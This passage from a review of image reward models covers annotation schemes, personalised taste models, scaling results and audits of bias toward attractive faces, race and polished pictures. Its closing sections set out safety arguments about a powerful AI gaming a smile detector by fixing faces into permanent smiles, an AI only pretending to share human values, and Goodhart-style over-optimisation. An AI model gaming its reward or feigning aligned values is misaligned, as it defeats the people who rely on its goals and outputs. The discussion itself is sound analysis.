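The objection is largely right, but the filter is less strict than it sounds. In one example, confidence was 98% although one of the nine annotators had dissented, so it is not simply the share of people who agreed. About 620,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs also did not go through the filter. These came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and users of the image generator Midjourney.

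Filtering out pairs with split votes can remove careless annotations, but annotators may also split because their tastes differ, and the votes alone don't show which is the case. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, and a 95–5 split to a gap of 2.94. A model trained mostly on near-unanimous pairs gets little evidence that some gaps should be small, so it may give very different scores to two pictures that people are divided over.

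### ERNIE-Image-Aes and earlier predictors

Baidu's aesthetic predictor, ERNIE-Image-Aes, learned from annotators' answers to a narrower question: which of two pictures looked more aesthetically pleasing? A line above each pair stated that this was the only criterion, and annotators saw no prompt. The pictures included snapshots, posters and anime as well as professional photographs.

Comparing every picture with every other would take too long, so Baidu organised the work like a Swiss chess tournament. In each round, annotators compared pictures with similar records, which concentrated the comparisons where the order was still uncertain. The tournament sorted the pictures into ten tiers. Baidu found that results became inconsistent when several annotators shared a tournament, because their standards conflicted. Each annotator therefore completed a tournament alone, and the team combined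 the labels afterwards.

These annotators had to pass a test too. According to the report, people vary considerably in "aesthetic sensitivity", and training alone does not reliably improve it. But as with HPSv3, someone could fail such a test because of unusual taste.

Baidu compared its predictor with three earlier ones on a set of 1,000 images, about half of them photographs. People trained in fine art, design or photography had ranked the images using the same tournament method.

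| Predictor | Correlation with human tiers |
|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.31 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.47 |
| UniPercept | 0.47 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.76 |

This is a large lead, but Baidu wrote the question, screened the annotators and chose the mix of images for both the training data and the test. Baidu made ERNIE-Image-Aes by training ArtiMuse further on its own labels, so those labels must account for much of the improvement over ArtiMuse. They may describe beauty better in general, or only the taste of people who pass Baidu's screening.

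The report also shows a few images that the older predictors seem to score wrongly. The LAION predictor gave high scores to anime and casual snapshots, while ArtiMuse and UniPercept gave high scores to black-and-white photographs. Baidu attributes the LAION predictor's scores to training data from communities that make AI-generated images, but Taylor and colleagues found that only about a third of the training images came from such communities.

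Baidu used its predictor while training its image generator. It sorted the training images into 10,000 categories and showed the generator the higher-scoring images in each category more often. This keeps rare subjects in the data, whereas a single cut-off like LAION's can remove most of a category that scores poorly.

### Personalised models

The models so far give each picture one score for everybody. To predict individual taste, developers need to know who gave each rating. For art, they often use LAPIS, a collection of 11,723 artworks, each rated from 0 to 100 by about 24 people. For photographs, they can use PARA, which has 31,220 pictures and 438 raters. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) notes that both collections also record raters' traits, such as age, education and experience of art.

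When Higashi removed the shared part of the LAPIS ratings, 62% of the variation remained. Some of this is noise, but part of it is very stable. Higashi split the artworks into two halves and calculated how much higher each person rated abstract art than figurative art in each half. The two differences correlated at 0.96 across people.

Maerten and colleagues built a personalised model called PAMELA for AI-generated pictures. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures, with around 15 people rating each one, and trained the model on these together with LAPIS and PARA. Its inputs are the picture, the prompt, some facts about the person and a list of numbers that stands for that person's taste. Training sets this list for everyone in the data. For a new person, the model works as follows:

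1. The person rates 15 pictures.
2. The model averages the features of these pictures, giving more weight to those with higher ratings.
3. It finds the five people in the training data whose averages are most similar.
4. It blends their taste lists and uses the result for the new person.

Maerten and colleagues tested PAMELA on 27 new people. The first column of figures shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two pictures a person had rated higher. The second shows how often each model correctly predicted which picture had the higher average rating. For that test, PAMELA received no information about individual people.

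| Model | Individual ratings | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |

PAMELA's advantage over HPSv3 for individuals is only two percentage points. Part of that gap may not come from personalisation, because PAMELA had trained on ratings from the same study and HPSv3 had not. Many pairs had similar ratings, and excluding them raised PAMELA's accuracy to nearly 80%.

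Pairs on which people disagree are a better test of personalisation, since a model that gives everyone the same score would be right about half the time. On these pairs, PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people whose other ratings it had trained on and 55.2% of the time for new people. So it had learned something about individual taste, but it could infer little about a new person's taste from 15 ratings.

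A simpler approach is to reuse the scores from existing reward models. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats the scores from several models as features and learns how much weight each person gives them. Iigaya and colleagues used the same method for paintings, with properties such as concreteness instead of reward scores. The learned combination predicted about 90% of choices by simulated users, whose preferences were weighted sums of these scores. For 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, it was more accurate than the best single score. But it can't represent a preference based on qualities that don't affect any of the scores.

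*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that takes a few of a person's past choices, generates written reasons that might explain them, and uses those reasons to judge new pictures. The model needs no further training for each user, and the user could in principle read the reasons and correct them.

These methods could be more useful if what they learn about someone's taste in one kind of picture also applied to other kinds. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) offers a way to test this, with personal ratings of artworks, fashion photographs and landscapes.

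### Larger models and more data

Language models have improved steadily with more parameters and data, so we might expect reward models to do the same. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for written answers, using 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users vote on replies. It trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair had more votes.

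With more training data, the models became steadily better at detecting answers with deliberate flaws. The largest also improved at recognising correct answers in mathematics and programming. But more data did not reduce the error on any of the three tests of subjective preferences, which used judgments by ordinary users, trained annotators and GPT-4. On these tests, the model with 72 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion.

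Style explains some of this. Early in training, the models were right about 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The models later relied less on length, which lowered their scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the medium one on the human judgments but remained slightly worse on GPT-4's, and more training data still didn't help.

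This doesn't prove that subjective preferences can't be learned at scale, because Stack Exchange users vote mainly on technical answers and their preferences may differ from those of the judges in the tests. Wang and colleagues also trained models directly on other preference data and measured how often the models matched ordinary users' choices.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
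|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| About 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 68.1% |

A hundred times more data and ten times more parameters together raised accuracy by less than five percentage points. The two datasets differed in ways other than size, so the gain may not be due to scale alone.

Scale seems to help more with pictures. When Ma and colleagues used a version of Qwen2-VL with two billion parameters instead of seven, HPSv3's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 66.3% on its own dataset and from 72.8% to 63.6% on Pick-a-Pic. *RewardDance* (2025) compared reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and found that the larger ones led generators to produce better pictures.

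The largest set of votes comes from Arena, a company whose website lets visitors compare the outputs of two anonymous models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters on more than 5 million of these votes (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, 2026). During training, they randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the pictures so that the score would depend less on these properties.

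To measure the value of more votes, they saved versions of the reward model at several points in training and used each to train the same image generator. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the new pictures with those from the original generator.

| Votes used for the reward model | Share of comparisons won by the new generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
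| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 percentage points, and the next 56-fold increase added only 3.5. Because an AI model made the comparisons and each result came from a single training run, the smaller differences may not be reliable.

The gains for pictures may come from better detection of flaws rather than a better grasp of taste. People who compare generated pictures also notice malformed hands and missing objects, and a larger network is probably better at detecting these. Training on preferences can weaken this ability. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that vision-language models became worse at tasks such as counting objects and identifying their arrangement after learning from people's choices.

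The remedy was to add a different kind of pair, with one picture and two prompts, only one of which describes the picture correctly. These pairs train a model to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, regardless of how attractive people find it. On prompts that specify particular objects, colours and positions, the resulting reward model improved generators more than HPSv3 did, although HPSv3 was trained on six times as many human preferences.

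## What tests of these reward models have found

HPSv3 gives the higher score to the picture people preferred in about 77% of new pairs from its own dataset. But the preferred picture is often prettier, sharper and closer to the prompt, so a model could do well by responding to only some of these differences. To find out what the scores depend on, researchers have tested reward models on pictures in which such qualities conflict.

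### Three explanations for a wrong score

Suppose someone asks for a blurred, badly lit photograph of a harbour, and a reward model gives a higher score to a sharp, sunny one. This could happen for three reasons:

- The model mislearned the judgment. Its annotators would have chosen the blurred photograph, but it had too few examples of such requests. More varied data would help.
- The judgment mixed in something else. The annotators had to weigh beauty and the prompt together, and they would have chosen the sunny photograph too. The model copied them correctly, so its developers need to ask a different question.
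- The average was the wrong target. Most people prefer the sunny photograph, but this user doesn't. More votes from the crowd won't help, because the model needs to know what this user wants.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show the same two photographs to the original annotators, vary the instructions, and ask the user. None of the three main audits did all of this, so some of their results fit more than one.

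### Requests for unpolished pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, ran a test much like the harbour example. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and used a language model to rewrite each one as a prompt for a picture with two to four qualities that people usually avoid, such as poor clarity, ugly colours or flat lighting. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that matched the prompt better.

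| Model | Learned from people's preferences | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

ImageReward is based on BLIP, and PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are based on CLIP. BLIP and CLIP are both networks trained to match pictures with text. All four reward models did worse on this test than the kind of network they started from, so the prompts were not too complicated for such networks. Learning from preferences seems to have made the models' scores depend less on what the user asked for. HPSv3, the best of these models at predicting ordinary choices, did worse than chance on this test.

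The unpolished picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, judging by the published accuracy and F1 scores, so a model that always chose it would have scored about 90% whatever the prompt. Guo and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which this imbalance affects much less and on which guessing scores 0.5. The models rank in a similar order on this measure, with HPSv3 at 0.39, CLIP at 0.81 and BLIP at 0.89.

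A language model, Qwen3-VL, decided which picture matched the prompt better, which Guo and colleagues reasoned is a question of fact, not taste. To check its decisions, they had 18 people label a sample of 40 cases that excluded potentially upsetting pictures. Excluding ties, Qwen3-VL agreed with the people 92% of the time. A second language model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85% of the main test. The sample was small, and Qwen3-VL had also written the prompts, but larger studies have found similar agreement. *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 matched the human consensus in 86% and 87% of 1,200 checks on generated pictures and their prompts.

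Language models are less dependable when asked which of two things is better. The judges in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* read the photo critiques in the same way but valued them differently, so they often disagreed about which critique was better, though they agreed on which AI models were strongest. Guo and colleagues therefore asked their judge the easier kind of question instead.

Nobody has asked HPSv3's annotators to judge these pairs, but they might also have chosen many of the polished pictures, because they had to consider detail and artistry along with the prompt. If so, the model correctly learned a judgment that combined image quality with how well the image matched the prompt.

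### Sad and angry faces

A second test by Guo and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They generated happy pictures and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models scored both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
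| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy picture higher in about four out of five cases. Most annotators probably wouldn't choose a smiling face as the better picture of anger, even if they found it more pleasant. The model seems to have mislearned their judgment, perhaps because few training prompts asked for such emotions.

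The editing itself could explain part of the gap. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real portraits in small steps. The LAION predictor and PickScore tended to score the unaltered portrait above both lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture instead lowered scores by a similar amount. In the emotion test, every happy picture was an original and every angry one was an edit, so a model with this tendency would score the happy version higher regardless of expression. HPSv2 did not show this pattern, and Xu did not test HPSv3.

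### Real paintings and aligned generators

Guo and colleagues tested whether the models undervalue established art by scoring real paintings paired with factual captions. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, calme et volupté*, an early Fauvist painting with deliberately unnatural colours, a score of 1.73, although the prompt asked for Fauvism. Pictures that Google's generator Nano Banana made from ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the Matisse was about 3.5 standard deviations lower. About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS collection also scored below generated pictures, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

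Low scores for famous paintings may accurately reflect annotators' taste. A painting can matter to art history without most people liking it, and many annotators might choose a glossy AI picture over the Matisse. The models may also be unreliable on paintings because they learned mostly from other kinds of picture. Guo and colleagues reply that a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid such styles whatever the cause. They are right about that, but the remedy still depends on the cause, because adding paintings to the training data would not help if most annotators disliked them.

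Guo and colleagues also compared preference-trained generators with the versions they came from. They measured how often the picture made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt better than the ordinary picture did.

| Original generator | Success | After training for aesthetics | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | DanceFlux | 36.3% |
| SDXL | 71.7% | Playground | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | The same, trained on PickScore | 68.7% |

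The last difference could be due to chance, so preference training does not always harm this ability much. Flux Krea succeeded 78% of the time even though its developers had trained it towards their own taste. It started from a rawer version of Flux, which may account for much of its advantage. Nano Banana succeeded 99% of the time, so following such prompts is possible.

DanceFlux, whose training rewards included HPSv2.1, also tended to clean up pictures that were already unpolished. Given a prompt for an anti-war image showing the horror of war, it produced a tidy scene with a warm feeling. HPSv3 scored this image 15.0, compared with 11.9 for Nano Banana's more critical picture. One example proves little, but it shows how a flaw in a generator can go unnoticed when the reward model shares it.

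### Attractive faces

People agree more about faces than about art, so facial beauty should be comparatively easy for a reward model to learn. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether facial beauty also raises scores that developers use to measure picture quality.

The researchers first ran an online study in which 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Some ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality, and others by their own aesthetic preference. Participants also rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked.

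Mannering and colleagues compared only the two real photographs in each set, so errors made by a generator could not explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether ranking for fidelity (p = 0.0018) or for aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). More trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so placing a face first may have made them more likely to call it attractive.

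A bias like this could affect leaderboards that turn votes into Elo ratings. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of *d* points means winning a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons. Mannering and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations using the participants' choices. In one set-up, less attractive real faces (average attractiveness rating 34.1) competed with more attractive generated ones (67.9). The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. In the reverse set-up, the real faces were more attractive, but by a smaller margin (63.5 against 53.7), and they finished only 12 points ahead. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be distorted, and the simulations do not measure how distorted any real leaderboard is.

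They then tested the reward models on 16,000 faces. They made these from 100 portraits by using a neural network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as blond hair, paleness and attractiveness, by four random amounts. The prompt was always "a photo of a face".

| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
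| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

More detailed captions, written by a language model for each face, generally weakened these correlations and eliminated ImageReward's. For CLIP and the LAION predictor, attractiveness was not among the five most strongly correlated attributes. Mannering and colleagues treat both as controls that had not learned from human preferences. That is true of CLIP, but the LAION predictor learned from people's ratings. Its result suggests that the type of picture and the question raters were asked also matter, not just whether the data came from people.

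Editing a face to make it more attractive can also change other things, such as how natural the picture looks. A penalty for editing, like the one Xu found, would not produce these correlations, because edits that made faces more attractive and edits that made them less attractive would both have lost points. But the network may produce better pictures when it makes faces more attractive, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, which means attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. The correlation is weaker than for edited faces but still clear.

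The study of people makes this the best evidence for the second explanation, that the judgment mixes in something else. People asked to rank fidelity still favoured attractive faces, and a model that learned from such rankings would do the same. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators covered fidelity, the prompt and harmlessness but didn't mention beauty or personal preference, and ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness. But the reward models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the instructions caused the weaker link.

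### Attempts to separate quality from attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues think a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. To bring this about, they adjusted each score *S* using a second model's estimate *A* of how attractive the face is:

*Ŝ* = *S* + *β*₀*A* + *β*₁

They chose the two constants to make the following total as small as possible:

‖*S* − *Ŝ*‖² + *λ* *I*(*A*; *Ŝ*)

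The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. In the second, *I* is the mutual information, which is zero when a face's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score. A larger *λ* puts more weight on removing the link.

The researchers set the constants using 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across the four reward models and five generators, the original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and none was above 0.11 afterwards.

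The adjustment carries over any bias in the model that estimates attractiveness, which matched human labels in 81% of test cases. It could also remove useful information, since a generated face with misshapen eyes is both unattractive and poor in quality. Mannering and colleagues did not test whether people agree more with the adjusted scores.

Asking annotators separate questions avoids this problem. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to HPSv3 that learned from separate judgments of how well a picture follows its prompt and how good it looks. It matched 88.1% of new judgments about prompts and 79.1% of those about looks. The question about looks covered many things, including correct anatomy, clear faces and realistic texture, so attractiveness could still influence the answers. The developers also discarded an annotator's choice if it differed from both HPSv3's and a language model's,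 which might remove some of the choices that HPSv3 gets wrong.

### Race and skin tone

Reward scores also vary with race and gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) compared scores for sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so these models were not simply linking White faces with good qualities. For prompts about occupations, reward models tended to score pictures of men higher for jobs that mostly men do, and pictures of women higher for jobs that mostly women do. Optimising a system for these scores can also change the people in its pictures.

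The matched pictures sometimes differed in other ways, such as earrings or the background. This matters because an audit that uses only generated faces can be wrong about both the direction and the size of a preference. In Xu's tests, the LAION predictor appeared to favour darker skin on 54 generated faces, but on the 210 real portraits the preference reversed and was more than six times smaller. The comparison by Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore needs repeating with real photographs, although Xu's results don't refute their findings, because race involves more than the lightness of skin.

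### Whose taste the LAION predictor encodes

Taylor and colleagues studied which images the LAION predictor scores highly. They examined the captions of about 1.2 billion web images it had already scored, and used it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt. They focused on scores of at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use to select high-quality pictures. About 625,000 of the web images, or one in 2,000, reached it.

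For the captions, they calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between a word and a high score:

PMI = log [*P*(word and high score) / (*P*(word) × *P*(high score))]

This measure is zero if the word appears in the captions of high-scoring images as often as chance would predict, positive if it appears more often and negative if less often. Captions that mentioned women were over-represented, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. "Woman" or "women" appeared in the captions of 15,706 high-scoring images, "gay" in 102 and "transgender" in nine. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more likely to pass the threshold than those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims.

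Captions describe pictures imperfectly, and different words go with different kinds of picture. For example, women may appear more often in fashion photographs and portraits, which might score well for other reasons. But Mannering and colleagues used edited faces, which kept the type of picture the same. The predictor's scores rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with a moustache. The researchers saw no clear pattern, but these results fit a preference for pictures of women.

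Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art.

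The type of object probably explains part of this. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition, but it had the lowest median score, 4.29, and the museum's holdings of it are mostly objects such as vases and statues. Only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art scored 6.5 or higher. To separate the effect of culture from that of medium, researchers would have to compare the same type of object across cultures. Whatever the cause, a filter at this threshold removes the art of whole regions.

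WikiArt contains mostly Western art, which makes the effect of style easier to see.

| Artist | Works in the collection | Works scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted city streets, and cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, compared with 4.94 for abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". That description may be too narrow, because Impressionist paintings scored slightly higher than Realist ones, and Hokusai's prints don't look like photographs. Pictures of recognisable views and people seem to score higher, whether or not they look like photographs.

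Many people seem to share this preference, including most of the online raters in Iigaya and colleagues' study. The predictor may therefore have learned common taste fairly well. If so, average taste was the wrong target for anyone who prefers Picasso. The predictor's preference could also come partly from errors in learning, because most of its training images came from photography contests, which had little reason to include cubist paintings or African sculpture.

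### The defence that the models do their job

Developers can reply that preference models are built to predict which picture most people would choose, and that most people who ask for a picture of a harbour want an attractive one. If voters favour attractive faces, a model that ignored attractiveness would predict their votes less accurately. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists as a statistical fact, but they object to using it to override what a particular user has asked for.

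This defence is strongest for attractive faces and for the LAION predictor, which isn't given a prompt and so can't be faulted for ignoring one. The problem in those cases is that developers treat a measure of popularity as a measure of quality. Taylor and colleagues recommend naming a score after what it measures. Users who want something else would then at least know that the score doesn't measure it.

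The defence is much weaker for HPSv3 on requests for angry faces, because HPSv3's score is supposed to reflect the prompt as well as beauty. The problem also occurs outside tests designed to reveal it. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that HPSv3 tends to reward attractive pictures that don't follow the prompt. The paper instead used Gemini 3 Flash as its main judge, and showed it each pair of pictures in both orders because a picture's position can influence the answer.

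### Newer multimodal judges

General vision-language models now match or beat many specialised reward models, especially on data the specialised models were not trained on. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares how often several judges agree with human choices between generated pictures. HPDv3 is the dataset built for HPSv3, while MM-RewardBench2 is a separate benchmark.

| Judge | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2 |
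|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with written criteria | 78.3% | 78.9% |

HPSv3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score about the same on HPSv3's own test data, HPDv3, but Gemini leads by 15 percentage points on the other benchmark. Much of HPSv3's accuracy therefore seems to depend on the pictures and annotators it learned from. Its successor, HPSv3++, scores 86.7% on HPDv3, well above Gemini, so specialised training still helps when the test resembles the training data.

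The written criteria in the last row come from a small number of human choices between pairs of pictures. A vision-language model explains why people might have preferred one picture in each pair, and a second step checks whether the explanation leads to the same choice. The model revises or discards explanations that fail, and combines the rest into a set of criteria for judging new pictures. Developers can read these criteria and remove any that reward cheerfulness or pretty faces, which they can't easily do with the weights of HPSv3.

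These judges may still have the biases found in the audits, despite their higher agreement. If the people who made the choices favoured attractive faces, a judge could raise its score by favouring them too. Guo and colleagues' test is more informative about these biases because its right answers depend on the prompt. GPT-5-Chat was right 85% of the time on that test, far more often than HPSv3 but less often than CLIP, a much older and smaller model.

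## What happens when a system optimises a learned taste

Researchers found the errors in HPSv3 and similar reward models by choosing pictures that were likely to expose them. Training a generator to raise the same scores can lead it to errors that nobody thought to test for. Writers on AI safety argued about this danger long before image generators worked well, using a smiling face as their main example.

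### Hibbard's plan and the smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward, so that the machines would learn to do whatever made people happy.

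Yudkowsky objected that an extremely powerful AI with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection self-contradictory because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple networks can learn.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky accepts that the AI could see the difference, but argues that this doesn't settle whether a smiley counts as a smile. If pictures had only four pixels, each black or white, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a person had labelled ten of them, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting the whole set would still fit every label. With real photographs, people can label only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, and how a machine sorts the rest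 depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. People reject the smiley because they know why they wanted smiles, and photographs of faces don't contain that information.

Yudkowsky adds that the plan would fail even with a perfect smile detector. A weak AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the plan would seem to work. A powerful one could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. The detector would classify every face correctly, but Hibbard wanted people to be happy.

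### Grace's learned faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is more hopeful. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI whose values lacked one human component, such as boredom, might repeat a single perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors.

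Grace thinks that an AI that learned her values as well as neural networks learn what faces look like might carry them out better than she does. It would not need to match her values exactly, because people's values differ and a future shaped by somebody else's would not necessarily be a disaster.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that small errors can be harmless if they are small everywhere. Suppose a model's ratings on a ten-point scale are never wrong by more than half a point. At worst, it overrates the picture it rates highest by half a point and underrates the best one by half a point, so its choice is at most one point worse than the best. This limit doesn't hold if the errors are small only on average, because the model might badly overrate a few pictures, and a search for the highest score tends to find those.

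Jenner and Treutlein also object that producing a typical face is different from finding whatever scores highest. Grace's faces came from two networks trained against each other, a generator that makes faces and a discriminator trained to tell them from photographs. The generator learns to make typical faces. Searching instead for the picture that the discriminator rates as most face-like does not produce a face. An AI meant to do better than any human example can't just produce typical examples, so they expect developers to rely on this kind of search.

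Defenders of Grace's comparison reply that good image generators don't work that way. They combine a score with a model of what real pictures look like, and a planning system could do the same. Critics answer that a system that stays close to familiar examples will also miss unfamiliar good outcomes.

### Knowing a value and pursuing it

An AI can also model a value accurately without pursuing it, as a swindler can understand what a victim hopes for. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that the real problem is communication, because no set of examples fully conveys a category like "good". Networks have since learned many vague human categories from examples, which weakens that argument. But Jenner and Treutlein point out that an AI may know that people don't want what it is doing. This knowledge helps only if developers can make the AI act on it.

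Grace accepts that training might produce a system that only pretends to share people's values, and that its real values could then be almost anything. Her example of AI-generated faces is not evidence about whether this would happen, because a face generator has no goals that could conflict with its knowledge.

### Goodhart's law

The critics' worry is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. How much less reliable it becomes depends on the errors in the measure.

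Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Measure the score and people's true liking in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that together they follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*. The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 on average. A picture with score *s* has an expected liking of *rs*, so the expected liking of the winner is

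3.24 × *r*

Maerten and colleagues measured how closely predictors' scores correlated with people's ratings of AI-generated pictures. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with average ratings, so the picture it scored highest would be about 1.91 standard deviations better than a typical one. The LAION predictor's correlation was 0.14, which would give a gain of 0.46. HPSv3's correlation with one person's ratings was 0.44, which would give a gain of 1.44.

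The picture HPSv3 scores highest would be less good than someone would expect from its score of 3.24, but it would still be very good. Searching through more pictures would find a better one. An imperfect correlation between a model's scores and human ratings is therefore not enough to cause *over-optimisation*, which means continuing to raise the model's score after human ratings have stopped improving.

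Heavy-tailed errors can cause it. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, where a value more than five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Suppose one picture in 1,000 has a feature, such as a gilt frame, that adds ten or more to its score but doesn't affect how much people like it. Suppose also that this bonus varies so much in size that the picture with the largest bonus always wins. With *r* = 0.588 for ordinary pictures, the expected liking of the winner is then as follows.

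| Pictures searched | Normal errors only | With rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.91 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 2.26 | 0.00 |

When the model's errors are rare but large, searching more pictures improves the result at first and then worsens it. Once the search is wide enough to include a picture with a gilt frame, which the model overrates, the model picks that picture, and people like it no more than an average one. Testing the model beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a test on 300 random pictures has a 74% chance of including no gilt frames. The model would then look as accurate as before.

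Training a generator on a score can be worse than using the same score to choose among finished pictures, because the generator can learn to produce pictures that its original version would almost never have made.

### Changes to the people in the pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that some reward models consistently rank pictures of White people highest. To test what happens when a system optimises those scores, they used generators that turn random noise into a picture in one step. Their program adjusted the noise 100 times to raise the picture's score, leaving the generator unchanged.

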